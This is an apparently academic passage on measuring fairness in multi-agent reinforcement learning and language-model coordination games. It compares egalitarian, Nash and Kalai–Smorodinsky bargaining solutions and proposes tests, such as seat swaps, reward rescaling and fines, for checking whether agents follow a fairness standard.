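Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied which conventions agents develop when their preferences differ. They used a larger version of Allelopathic Harvest with 24 agents and five berry colours. In one experiment, 11 agents preferred red, groups of 5, 4 and 4 each preferred a different colour, and none preferred the fifth. Each group planted its own colour at first, but the blue group and then the yellow group later switched to red.

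Whether this is fair depends strongly on which solution is used. Suppose every agent eats the same number of berries whichever colour prevails, and a failure to coordinate is worth zero. If all the berries are red, each of the 11 agents that prefer red earns 2 per berry and each of the other 13 earns 1. Under the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the colour would be chosen by an equal lottery among the four favourites, which gives every agent an average of 1.25 per berry. Always choosing red scores 80 per cent by that standard, because the 13 agents that prefer other colours earn 1 rather than 1.25.

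The Nash solution is to choose red every time, because the Nash product has one factor for each agent. Moving one percentage point of probability from red to the favourite of the group of five would reduce the product, since it would lower 11 payoffs by half a per cent and raise only five by 1 per cent. A convention that always favours the largest group can therefore score 100 per cent on the Nash product. If the fallback, which is what agents earn without coordinating, were more than a sixth of a berry's minority value, the Nash solution would give some probability to another colour.

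Köster and colleagues also varied how much a minority cared about its favourite colour. There were 16 agents in the larger group, which earned 2 for their favourite berry, and eight in the smaller one. When the smaller group's reward for its favourite was very high, it could shift the planting towards its own colour. Under the same assumptions as before, raising that reward from 2 to 5 changes how often each solution picks the minority's colour:

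| Solution | Reward of 2 | Reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 62% |
| Egalitarian | 50% | 20% |

The agents moved toward the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and away from the egalitarian one. They were not necessarily following either solution, since a larger reward also gives the minority a stronger incentive to plant. The experiment also doesn't test scale invariance, because it raised the reward for one colour and left the others at 1.

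Features unrelated to fairness also affected who benefited. With four groups of equal size, making one colour brighter was enough to determine which berry prevailed. When all the berries started yellow, agents kept them yellow even if every agent preferred red and switching would have doubled the reward for each berry.

In a further experiment, Köster and colleagues filled the 24 places at random from 12 trained networks, so the most common colour preference could change between episodes. The agents had learned a convention, but they didn't learn to switch to the colour that most of the current group preferred.

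### Language models dividing disks without talking

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the players cannot communicate. Two players, blue and orange, each assign every disk on a board to either blue or orange. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value. If they disagree about a disk, both lose 20 per cent of its value. The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with recorded choices by students, and compared it with simple programs.

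When both players claim every disk, each loses 20.8 points over the ten boards, so the disks must be worth 104 in total. Each disk is worth the same to both players, so if this outcome is the disagreement point, all three solutions give each player 52, allowing a lottery where the disks do not divide evenly. The egalitarian share below is the smaller of the two players' gains over −20.8, divided by 72.8, the gain each would get at that solution.

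| Blue player | Orange player | Payoffs (blue, orange) | Share of the 104 points | Egalitarian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | (23.8, 27.6) | 49% | 61% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Person | (29.1, 31.7) | 58% | 69% |
| Person | GPT-oss-120B | (27.7, 33.6) | 59% | 67% |
| Program that claims everything | Person | (37.5, −11.1) | 25% | 13% |
| Program that gives each disk to the nearer player | Person | (31.7, 33.9) | 63% | 72% |

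The model earned 2.6 points less than its human partner when it played blue and 5.8 points more when it played orange. Most of the gap as orange comes from the seat, since orange also earned 3.8 points more than blue when people played each other. Averaged over both seats, the model led its partner by only 1.6 points, so testing it only as orange could have made it look as though it took advantage of people.

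A benchmark that averages only the tested agent's own returns can miss differences in what its partners earn. Playing blue without special instructions, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B each earned about 28.5 points on average. The recorded orange players earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one.

### A fair outcome does not show that an agent is fair

A bargaining score describes an outcome that at least two agents produced together, so it may be high for reasons that have little to do with the agent under test, such as a compliant partner. Suppose an agent always insists on the convention it prefers, and its partner is the copier, so the agent gets its favourite outcome in either seat. In the second seat, it insists on S and reaches (2, 2), a perfect egalitarian score. In the first seat, it insists on B and the egalitarian share falls to 50 per cent.

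Luck can have the same effect, since an agent may have learned to play S because of a random seed and have no tendency to protect the worse-off agent. The game can also make a fair outcome easy to reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperate score perfectly under all three solutions, but this doesn't show how either would divide an unequal gain.

To learn about the agent, an evaluator has to change the situation and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as a standard of fairness would require. Nydegger and Owen did this with people by capping one player's earnings and by giving the players chips of different value. The same method works for learned agents.

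### Tests that change the game

The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game is simple enough that we can calculate each solution exactly. Suppose that the agents always match and vary only in how often they choose B. The table shows how often they would choose B under each solution after one change to the original game.

| Change | What it tests | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
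| None | Starting point | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The agents swap seats | Symmetry | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Double the second agent's rewards | Scale invariance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Allow B in at most 75% of rounds | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Raise the second agent's payoff under B from 1 to 1.4 | Monotonicity | 0% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Fine the second agent 1 for each mismatch | Response to a worse fallback | 33% | 100% | 60% |

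Swapping the agents' seats should not change how the payoff is divided between the seats. An advantage comes from the agent if that agent gets more than the reference payoff in both seats, and from the seat if whichever agent sits first always gets more.

Doubling the second agent's rewards changes only the egalitarian solution, which becomes an equal mixture of B and S. All of that agent's rewards have to double, including any penalties, or the test changes the agent's preferences as well as its units.

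*Limiting B* removes only options that agents playing the fair coin were not using. It also lowers the first agent's ideal payoff from 4 to 3.5, which moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (2.8, 1.6). Agents that follow the Nash or egalitarian solution should not change their behavior.

Raising the second agent's payoff under B enlarges the payoff set without changing either agent's ideal payoff. The Nash solution moves to B in every round, and the second agent's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4 even though the change was in its favour. Its payoff rises to about 1.63 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and stays at 2 under the egalitarian solution.

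*Fining the second agent for a mismatch* moves the disagreement point to (0, −1). All three solutions then give that agent less: 1 under Nash, 1.4 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 1.67 under the egalitarian solution. This test shows whether agents exploit a partner's weak position, and it does not correspond to an axiom in the earlier comparison. If the division stays the same, the agents may be following a standard that does not depend on threats, or they may not have noticed the fine.

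An evaluator should add a control that changes something none of the solutions depends on. Berry colour in the experiment by Köster and colleagues is an example. The agents' response to brightness would count against any claim that they were following a bargaining solution. For language models, the order of the options is a good control. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, after long reasoning, often just chose the first item in a randomly ordered list. If a model chooses B only when B is listed first, its division of the gains reflects the order of the options rather than a bargaining solution.

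An evaluator can test a language model by stating the new payoffs in its prompt. A reinforcement learning policy usually does not observe the reward function, so changing the rewards after training has no effect on its behaviour and it would pass the scale test trivially. The evaluator has to train new agents in each version of the game instead. Even then, the agents may pass for reasons unrelated to fairness. The agents in *Melting Pot 2.0*, for example, use a component that normalises the scale of returns during learning, which could make their behaviour insensitive to reward units.

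Some of these tests also need many training runs. If each run ends with the agents always choosing B or always choosing S, each version would need nearly 400 runs to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the frequency of B from 50 to 40 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. About a dozen runs of each version would be enough to detect the rise from 50 to 100 per cent that the Nash solution predicts in two of the tests.

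No published study appears to have run the whole set of tests on learned agents. Aharon and colleagues placed their model in both seats, and Stastny and colleagues' Coin Game results show the effect of swapping two agents' standards. The minority experiment by Köster and colleagues comes closest to rescaling a reward. They also disabled a beam that agents used to remove one another from the game, and the agents then agreed more fully on one colour. Disabling the beam removed an option the agents had been using, so it does not test independence of irrelevant alternatives.
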